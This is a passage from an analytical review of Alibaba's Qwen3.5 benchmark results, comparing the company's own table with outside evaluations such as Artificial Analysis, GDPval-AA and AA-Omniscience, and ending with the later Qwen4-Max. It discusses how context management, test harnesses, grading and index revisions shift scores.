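| BrowseComp | facts that are hard to find | 65.8 | 67.8 | 59.2 | 69.0 / 78.6 |
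| BrowseComp-zh | the same in Chinese | 76.1 | 62.4 | 66.8 | 70.3 |
| WideSearch | collecting many facts | 76.8 | 76.4 | 68.0 | 74.0 |
| Seal-0 | questions with conflicting search results | 45.0 | 47.7 | 45.5 | 46.9 |

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with short answers that are easy to check but hard to find. A model may need dozens of searches to answer one, and everything it reads stays in its context window. Once the window is full, the run ends unless the harness removes some of the text.

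Alibaba tried two ways of clearing old material from the model's context. Context folding deletes older search results and web pages once their total length reaches a threshold, but keeps the more recent ones. Qwen3.5 scored 69.0 with this method. Discard-all deletes the entire history of tool use, and the model starts again from the original question. This raised the score to 78.6.

Discard-all frees more space, but it also gives the model a fresh attempt. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another model that uses the method, compares it to trying repeatedly until the model finds an answer that it can verify. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the model always recognises a failure, the chance of success within *k* independent attempts is

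1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If each attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 75 percent of the time, and at least one of three would succeed 87.5 percent of the time. The real gain is smaller because a model that fails a question once is likely to fail it again.

Other models also gain from context management. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives BrowseComp scores with and without it.

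| Model | Without context management | With context management |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 74.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.8 | 59.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.0 | 57.8 |

Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 used discard-all, so their scores of 74.9 and 67.6 are the right ones to compare with Qwen3.5's 78.6. Qwen3.5's lead over Kimi K2.5 is just large enough to be meaningful.

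Qwen's 78.6 is not directly comparable with the one score Alibaba's table gives for each US model, because the runs behind those scores did not use the same restarts. The table's 59.2 for Gemini is the score with an unspecified kind of context management. Its 67.8 for Claude is ten points above the higher of Moonshot's figures, so it must come from a different setup. OpenAI does not explain in its launch post how GPT-5.2 handled its context.

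The 69.0 score is the fairer one to use, and it puts Qwen3.5 1.2 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, 3.2 ahead of GPT-5.2 and 9.8 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. A gap of about 3.6 points could be due to chance, so only the lead over Gemini is clearly larger than chance could explain.

An outside test produced much lower scores. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5 on 100 BrowseComp questions five times each, with at most 100 turns per question.

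| Method | Correct answers (%) | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| No context management | 35.0 | 21.7 |
| Deleting all tool results except the last | 44.6 | 40.8 |
| Keeping recent results and summarising the rest | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| Handing parts of the search to sub-agents | 54.0 | 57.4 |

The low scores do not contradict Alibaba's, since the search tools, questions and limits were different. They are mainly useful for showing why context management helps. Without it, 53 percent of runs ended with Qwen3.5 giving up or offering a wrong answer that it had described as uncertain. It never ran out of turns or space. Xia and colleagues found that models tend to give up as failed searches accumulate in the context, and deleting the record of those failures makes them continue. Telling Qwen3.5 to keep searching had almost no effect.

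When the researchers ran Qwen3.5 several times without context management, so that the harness deleted nothing, and took the answer from the shortest run, it scored 56.7, more than 20 points higher than in a single run. The gain from discard-all therefore probably comes largely from additional searching.

Testers also set different limits on searching. *Step 3.5 Flash* allowed up to 1,000 steps. *AgentSwing* (2026) allowed 400 turns and measured DeepSeek-V3.2 at 58.0 with discard-all, almost ten points below DeepSeek's own result with the same strategy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* argues that benchmark comparisons must account for the amount of computation used. Alibaba does not say how many steps Qwen3.5 needed for either score.

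Grading can change search benchmark scores by a few points. Anthropic used a different grading prompt to regrade existing answers from GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of web pages. The score rose from 70.1 to 72.9 because the earlier grader had rejected some correct answers.

Qwen3.5 has less of an advantage on the other search benchmarks. GPT-5.2 leads it by 5.8 points on the Chinese version of BrowseComp. Qwen3.5 is third on WideSearch, where Alibaba used no context management. The four models score within three points of each other on Seal-0, which has only about 110 questions, so the differences are too small to rank them.

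### Humanity's Last Exam with tools

Tools change the ranking on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) completely. Qwen3.5 goes from last of the four models to first.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.5 | 45.5 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5 | 45.8 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 28.7 | 48.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.2 | 49.8 | 19.6 |
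| Kimi K2.5 | 30.1 | 50.2 | 20.1 |

Qwen3.5's lead is narrow. It is ahead of Gemini by 2.5 points, GPT-5.2 by 2.8 and Claude by 4.9, and with 2,500 questions, a gap needs to be about 2.8 points to be statistically significant. OpenAI reports 50.0 for GPT-5.2 Pro with tools, which is higher than Qwen3.5's score. The size of Qwen3.5's gain has several possible explanations.

A search engine can supply facts that Qwen3.5 lacks, but that cannot fully explain why some models gain more from tools than others. Among the four models, those with lower scores without tools gained more. However, Claude and the three Chinese models all score within about two points of each other without tools, and the Chinese models gain at least seven points more than Claude.

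Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 may be better at searching than the US models. Alibaba and Moonshot both put a lot of reinforcement learning into agent tasks, and web search is an obvious task to train this way. Kimi K2.5 is more than 20 points ahead of Claude and Gemini on BrowseComp without context management, which fits this explanation. Qwen3.5's results on WideSearch and Seal-0 fit it less well, since the US models do about as well there.

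The setups also differed. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, Moonshot gave its model a search engine, a browser and a code interpreter, and removed old tool results when the context grew too long. It also told the model in the prompt that the problem was very difficult and that it must use tools. Alibaba says most of its search agents removed old results in a similar way, but it does not list their tools. Each company could adjust its harness to suit its own model. The scores for GPT-5.2 and Gemini, however, match figures already in Moonshot's table. Running all six models in one harness would show how much of the difference in scores comes from the setup.

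Models may also find the answers online. HLE's questions have been public since early 2025, so a search could lead to a copy of the exam or a discussion of a question. Testers can block such pages, but neither Alibaba's notes nor Moonshot's longer description of its settings mentions blocking them. Access to these pages could have affected any of the models' scores.

Many of the exam's official answers are wrong. If Qwen3.5 gave those wrong answers more often with tools than without, that would suggest copying. Alibaba has a corrected answer key and could make this comparison, but it published only the total scores.

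### Software work

| Test | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.0 | 80.9 | 76.2 | 76.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 72.0 | 77.5 | 65.0 | 69.3 |
| SecCodeBench | 68.7 | 68.6 | 62.4 | 68.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 54.0 | 59.3 | 54.2 | 52.5 |

In SWE-bench Verified, the model gets a program's source code and a description of a real bug. It searches the files and edits the code, and automated tests then check whether the bug is gone. Qwen3.5 fixed about 382 of the 500 bugs, one more than Gemini, 18 fewer than GPT-5.2 and 22 fewer than Claude. All of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

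SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 problems in nine programming languages. Claude's 8.2-point lead over Qwen3.5 is just large enough to be conclusive, but it would not be if Anthropic's own figure for Claude, 76.2, were used. On SecCodeBench, which tests whether code is secure, Qwen3.5 is level with Claude and GPT-5.2 and six points ahead of Gemini.

Qwen3.5 came last on Terminal-Bench 2, but that result alone is weak evidence that it is worse than the other three models. It trails GPT-5.2 and Gemini by only one or two of the 89 tasks and Claude by six. A gap would need to be almost 15 points, or about 13 tasks, to be conclusive. Still, Claude and GPT-5.2 beat Qwen3.5 on all four coding tests, so both are probably somewhat better at coding. Qwen3.5 beats Gemini on three of the four.

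The harness seems to matter more on Terminal-Bench than on SWE-bench. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports 72 to 74 percent on SWE-bench Verified across several harnesses, with and without thinking. On Terminal-Bench, the same model scored 46.4 in one harness with thinking on and 39.3 in the Terminus harness with thinking off. DeepSeek and Moonshot both turned thinking off in Terminus because Terminus did not work with how their models manage reasoning text.

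In Alibaba's table, the older Qwen3-Max-Thinking is only 1.1 points behind Qwen3.5 on SWE-bench Verified but 30 points behind on Terminal-Bench. A similar problem might explain the larger gap. If Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 22.5 on Terminal-Bench partly because it fit poorly with the harness, the improvement in the model itself is smaller than 30 points.

SWE-bench Pro is harder than SWE-bench Verified and leaves more room for scores to differ. Anthropic reports 52.0 for Claude Opus 4.5 on Pro, compared with 80.9 on Verified. OpenAI reports 55.6 on Pro for GPT-5.2, and Moonshot reports 50.7 for Kimi K2.5. Alibaba's table does not include SWE-bench Pro.

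### Training in many environments

The Decoder reported that Qwen3.5's biggest gains are in agent tasks, and Alibaba's table supports this. Among the table's 40 language rows, the eight largest gains over Qwen3-Max-Thinking are all on agent tests. The Decoder's example, τ²-bench, is a poor one because the gain there is only 2.1 points, the smallest on any of the six general agent tests.

Alibaba credits the improvement mainly to reinforcement learning in many more environments. An environment is a task plus the tools, data and grading rule it needs. For example, a customer-service environment could consist of a policy, a database, a simulated customer and a check of the database's final state.

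Training this way is slow because some attempts at a task take far longer than others. Alibaba therefore separated the computers that run the attempts from those that update the model, so training can continue while long attempts are still running. Some attempts then come from a slightly outdated version of the model, so the system has to limit how outdated they can be. Alibaba Cloud says this and other changes made training three to five times as fast.

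The number of environments is unclear. Qwen mentions "million-agent environments" in its model card, while Alibaba Cloud says its system can support millions of agent setups and environments. Alibaba Cloud's figure describes the system's capacity, so it doesn't show how many different tasks the model trained on.

Alibaba's evidence is a chart of average ranks on the general agent tests other than τ²-bench. Average rank is a poor measure of the size of a gain, because a model can move up a place by gaining half a point or stay in place after gaining ten. When ranked only against the US models, the finished Qwen3.5 averages 2.6 on these tests, GPT-5.2 and Claude both average 2.2, and Gemini averages 3.0.

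An experiment by DeepSeek gives some independent support to Alibaba's claim that variety in training tasks matters. DeepSeek took a version of its model from before reinforcement learning and trained it only on many kinds of artificial agent tasks. Its scores rose substantially on τ²-bench, MCP-Mark and a third tool-use test, although the training included none of their environments. Another version, trained only on search and coding environments, did not improve on these tests.

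But part of Qwen3.5's improvement in software work came before reinforcement learning. In Alibaba's tests on a simplified version of SWE-bench, its base model scored 43.3, compared with 31.8 for the base model of Qwen3-235B.

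## What outside testers found

Artificial Analysis runs every model itself, so there is much less doubt about settings than with Alibaba's table. According to its published method, it uses the same prompts and grading rules for all models and lets reasoning models write as many tokens as their developers allow. It retries a failed request up to 30 times and withholds results that persistent failures have distorted. Handling failures this way matters for GPT-5.2, which often returned nothing in Moonshot's visual tests.

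Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are for GPT-5.2 at maximum reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Pro at high, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3.5 with thinking on.

The company combines its results into one number, the Intelligence Index. Version 4.0, used from January to June 2026, averaged ten benchmarks in four equally weighted categories: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability. Of these benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and IFBench are also in Alibaba's table, but several are not, including CritPt, a set of 71 unpublished physics problems. The best models solve nearly all of the index's customer-service tasks, but GPT-5.2 solved only 11.6 percent of CritPt, Gemini 9.1 percent and Claude 4.6 percent, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Because scores vary so much between benchmarks, an index score of 50 doesn't mean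 a model gets half the questions right on a typical test.

The index is in English and mostly text. It leaves out nearly everything in the vision half of Alibaba's table, where Qwen3.5 does best.

Artificial Analysis also used an older Alibaba model, Qwen3-235B, to play the customer in the customer-service test and to grade answers about long documents. Any bias this grader had towards other Qwen models was small, since most models' index scores moved by less than a point when Artificial Analysis replaced it and two other graders in August.

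### The index in February

Artificial Analysis published its results for Qwen3.5 on 17 February 2026, the day after the release. All scores in the table are from version 4.0.

| Model | Weights | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | closed | 50 or 51 |
| GLM-5 | open | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 48 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | 47 |
| Qwen3.5 | open | 45 |
| Qwen3-235B | open | 29 |

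DeepLearning.AI gives GPT-5.2 a score of 51, and The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a...* gives it 50.

Qwen3.5 was third among open-weight models, behind Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, an almost twice as large model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It trailed the three US models by three to six points. This agrees fairly well with the language half of Alibaba's table, where each US model beats Qwen3.5 more often than not, usually by a little. Qwen3.5's 16-point gain over Alibaba's previous large open-weight model also confirms that the company had made a lot of progress.

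Qwen3.5 was also much cheaper to run. The Decoder reports that the full test suite cost $2,322 for GPT-5.2, $1,510 for Claude and $988 for Gemini. Qwen3.5 generated about 86 million tokens, which would cost about $310, plus the cost of input, at the $3.60 per million that Artificial Analysis used (The Decoder had reported $2.40). For someone who can accept a score a few points lower, the lower cost is probably the best argument for the model in any of the outside results.

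By June, Qwen3.5 was no longer the cheapest option. That month, DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight Chinese model, scored 44 on a newer version of the index at $0.04 per task. In its later results on almost the same version, Qwen3.5 scored 34 at $0.36 per task.

### Why 45 became 34

A later Artificial Analysis page on the Qwen3.5 release gives the model an index score of 34, lower than before because Artificial Analysis had made the index harder.

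In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1. It removed IFBench, one of Qwen3.5's best tests, because the leading models' scores had become too similar. It also replaced the coding and customer-service tests with harder ones, upgraded a test of office work and gave agent tasks more weight.

Replacing the customer-service test's telecom tasks with banking tasks could lower a model's index score by more than six points. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 98.7 percent on the old telecom tasks, while the best model in late summer scored 51.3 percent on the new banking tasks. The estimate assumes that a model's score falls from 98.7 to 51.3 percent and that the test counts for 14 percent of the index, its weight in version 4.1.

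The score of 34 comes from version 4.1.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that this August update changed most scores by less than a point, so nearly all of the drop must have come with version 4.1.

Version 5.0 of the index followed in October and lowered scores again. Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max scored 46 in August, and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.7 Max* now lists it at 29. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* now lists Qwen3.8 Max, which is much larger than Qwen3.5, at 34, the same score Qwen3.5 received on an earlier version. The matching scores don't mean that Alibaba made no progress in half a year. Reports from around Qwen3.8 Max's release, when the index was close to the version that gave Qwen3.5 its 34, put the newer model at 56 to 58.

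Qwen3.5's score of 34 isn't comparable with Gemini's 48 or Claude's 49, which are version 4.0 scores. Qwen3.5 scored 45 on version 4.0.

### Professional work: GDPval-AA

GDPval-AA tests whether a model can do work that people are paid to do. OpenAI developed its 220 tasks with professionals from the 44 occupations they cover. In one task, the model plays the role of a department supervisor in an electronics shop and has to create a daily task list that staff can divide up and initial, and that a manager can sign. The model can browse the web and run commands on a computer, and it submits its work as files such as documents, slides or spreadsheets.

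There is no single correct answer to a task like this, so the grading is comparative. A judge model sees two models' work on the same task, without knowing which model produced which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Artificial Analysis then converts the results into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If one model's rating is *D* points below another's, its expected share of wins against that model is

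1 / (1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>)

with a tie counting as half a win.

Qwen3.5 had a GDPval-AA rating of 1,221 when it came out. About a month earlier, DeepLearning.AI had reported 1,428 for GPT-5.2 and 1,399 for Claude. These ratings aren't directly comparable, because they shift as new models join and Artificial Analysis recalculates them. For example, VentureBeat had reported 1,442 for GPT-5.2 when the new index launched. If the ratings were comparable, the 207-point gap to GPT-5.2 would mean that Qwen3.5 wins about 23 percent of their comparisons. An archived copy of Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* from 6 March 2026 has ratings from the same day, which allow a fair comparison.

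| Model | Rating | Margin | Qwen3.5's expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,462 | −32 / +36 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,400 | −25 / +34 | 25% |
| Qwen3.5 | 1,212 | −29 / +29 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,201 | −34 / +30 | 52% |

On the same day, the gap to GPT-5.2 was 250 points rather than 207. GPT-5.2 and Claude were better than Qwen3.5 at this work by margins several times larger than the uncertainty, while Gemini was level with Qwen3.5. Gemini 3 Pro was the original judge, but its low rating gives no sign of bias towards its own work.

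Qwen3.5's gap to Claude and GPT-5.2 is much larger than Alibaba's agent results suggest. In the company's table, Qwen3.5 is usually a close second or third on general agent tasks. Those tests mostly check whether the model made the right tool calls or left a database in the right state. None compares finished documents, so a model can do well on them without being able to write a good presentation.

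Ratings on this leaderboard also depend on the software used to run the model. The leaderboard rated some of the companies' consumer apps on the same tasks. Gemini 3 Pro had a rating of 972 in Google's app, 229 points lower than in Artificial Analysis' harness. Claude Opus 4.5's rating was 81 points lower in Anthropic's app than in the harness. The gap between the two Gemini ratings was almost as large as the gap between Qwen3.5 and GPT-5.2.

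Thinking did not help Qwen3.5. Its rating was 1,255 with thinking off, slightly higher than with it on, though the margins of error overlap. Claude's ratings show the same small difference. GPT-5.2's rating, by contrast, fell from 1,462 to 1,235 without reasoning, which put it level with Qwen3.5.

Most of the smaller Qwen3.5 models did worse. With thinking on, the 122-billion-parameter model was rated 1,136, the 35-billion one 933, the 9-billion one 752 and the smallest, with 0.8 billion, 325. The exception is the 27-billion-parameter model, whose rating of 1,206 is practically the same as the largest model's. This may be partly because it uses more parameters for each token than the largest model does. A company that wants an open model only for tasks like these could probably use the 27-billion-parameter one.

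### Knowing when not to answer: AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities, which the model has to answer without web search. The model can decline to answer, and the benchmark penalises wrong answers. Most benchmarks score a wrong answer the same as no answer, which rewards guessing.

Artificial Analysis reports three numbers. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is

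incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

and the index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. In February, Qwen3.5 had an accuracy of 30 percent and a hallucination rate of 88 percent. Of every 100 questions, it therefore failed to answer 70 correctly, and on 88 percent of those, or about 62, it gave a wrong answer. The index is 30 − 62, or −32.

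Gemini's 88 percent hallucination rate is not the share of all its answers that were wrong. DeepLearning.AI mistakenly defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but it also reports 54 percent accuracy for Gemini, and the two figures would add up to 142 percent of the answers.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* has slightly later results for all four models. The three middle columns of the next table show each model's outcomes per 100 questions, calculated from its accuracy and hallucination rate.

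| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 56 | 40 | 4 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 46 | 32 | 22 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 44 | 45 | 11 | −1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 89% | 31 | 61 | 8 | −30 |

Qwen3.5 stands out for combining a high hallucination rate with little knowledge. The rate alone is not unusual, and Gemini's is even higher. Both models almost never declined to answer, but Gemini answered correctly more than half the time. When Qwen3.5 gave an answer, it was wrong about two times in three, compared with about half the time for GPT-5.2 and 42 percent of the time for Claude and Gemini. The questions are deliberately hard, so the error rate in everyday use should be much lower.

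These results fit other evidence, such as Epoch AI's results on SimpleQA Verified, that Qwen3.5 knows fewer facts than the US models. They also show that it usually doesn't tell the user when it is unsure. Among other open-weight models of the time, Kimi K2.5 had an index of −11 and GLM-5 had −1. GLM-5 answered fewer questions correctly than Qwen3.5, at 27 percent, but it gave a wrong answer to only 34 percent of the questions it didn't get right.

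With thinking off, Qwen3.5 got 24 of 100 questions right and 60 wrong. With thinking on, it got 31 right and still got about 60 wrong. The extra correct answers came from questions it had previously declined or only partly answered. More thinking can also make a model answer questions it should decline. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 61 percent at medium effort and 80 percent at maximum effort.

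Alibaba's table doesn't measure whether a model admits that it doesn't know something. HallusionBench, despite its name, is a vision test. The omission is the most important one that the outside tests reveal, because someone asking about a drug or a tax rule may be unable to spot a confident wrong answer. Web search should reduce the problem where it is available.

Alibaba has since lowered the hallucination rate a lot. The Decoder reports rates of 23 percent for Qwen3.7 Max and 40 percent for Qwen3.8 Max, both with an accuracy of about 31 percent. That is about as accurate as Qwen3.5, but Qwen3.7 Max gives about 16 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 61.

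### What users prefer

Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks models by users' votes. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Qwen3.8 Max was second in Arena's ranking for images and fourth for building websites. At about the same time, it was fifth on the Artificial Analysis index.

Alibaba says it built Qwen3.8 Max from Qwen3.5, so the high rank for images fits the February table, where vision was Qwen3.5's strongest area. This is only indirect evidence about Qwen3.5, because Qwen3.8 Max has six times as many parameters and had additional training. But Alibaba did not control the questions or the grading, and its models still did best with images.

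### Qwen4-Max, nine months later

Alibaba's claims about its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, diverged widely from an outside index. The model launched on 16 November 2026. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). Deccan Chronicle reported Alibaba's claim that the model scored near the top of coding benchmarks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

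*Qwen4-Max* (Schock, 2026) reports that Qwen4-Max scored 43 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the leading Western models scored between 60 and 65. Artificial Analysis' own figure for Qwen3.8 Max is 34, nine points lower. *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%* (一水, 2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, also reports a nine-point improvement and adds that the cost of running the tests fell by about 67 percent.

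Alibaba's "near the top" claim was about coding, which makes up a quarter of the index, so the gap of about 20 points on the full index doesn't necessarily contradict it. Two outside rankings also support part of what Alibaba said. In one of them, Arena's ranking for building websites, Qwen4-Max was sixth with 1,750 points, just behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

The second ranking is the current version of the office-work test, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*.

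| Model | Rating |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,866 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,830 |
| Qwen4-Max | 1,809 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,767 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,733 |

Qwen4-Max ranks seventh overall, and the formula predicts that it would win 42 percent of the time against the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. In March, the predicted figure for Qwen3.5 against GPT-5.2 was only 19 percent. The ratings are not comparable because Artificial Analysis has changed the judges and the scale's reference point, but Qwen's gap to the leader has clearly narrowed on this kind of work.

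That result does not count towards Qwen4-Max's index score of 43, because Artificial Analysis had removed GDPval-AA from the index in October, when it introduced version 5.0. The company still tests office work in other ways, but including GDPval-AA would probably have put Qwen4-Max somewhat closer to the leaders. Outside testers run the same tests on every model, but their choice of tests affects the results.

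### Do other developers' scores drop too?

Claude and Gemini both scored lower in Epoch AI's runs of SWE-bench Verified than in their developers' own. On GPQA Diamond, outside testers' scores were lower than the developers' by 3.4 points for the hosted version of Qwen3.5, 1.4 for GPT-5.2 and 1.0 for Claude, while Gemini scored 1.1 points higher than Google had reported. The difference between Qwen3.5's drop and GPT-5.2's is about four questions, which is too few to show that Alibaba inflates its scores more than its competitors do.

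The choice of tests seems to matter more than the scores on any one of them. Artificial Analysis and Alibaba reached similar conclusions where they measured similar abilities, with Qwen3.5 strong at following instructions and slightly behind in reasoning. It was far behind on GDPval-AA and AA-Omniscience, which Alibaba did not include. US developers also choose which results to publish. GPT-5.2 leads on GDPval-AA, which uses tasks that OpenAI designed, but it did poorly on AA-Omniscience, which OpenAI did not design, giving slightly more wrong answers than right ones.
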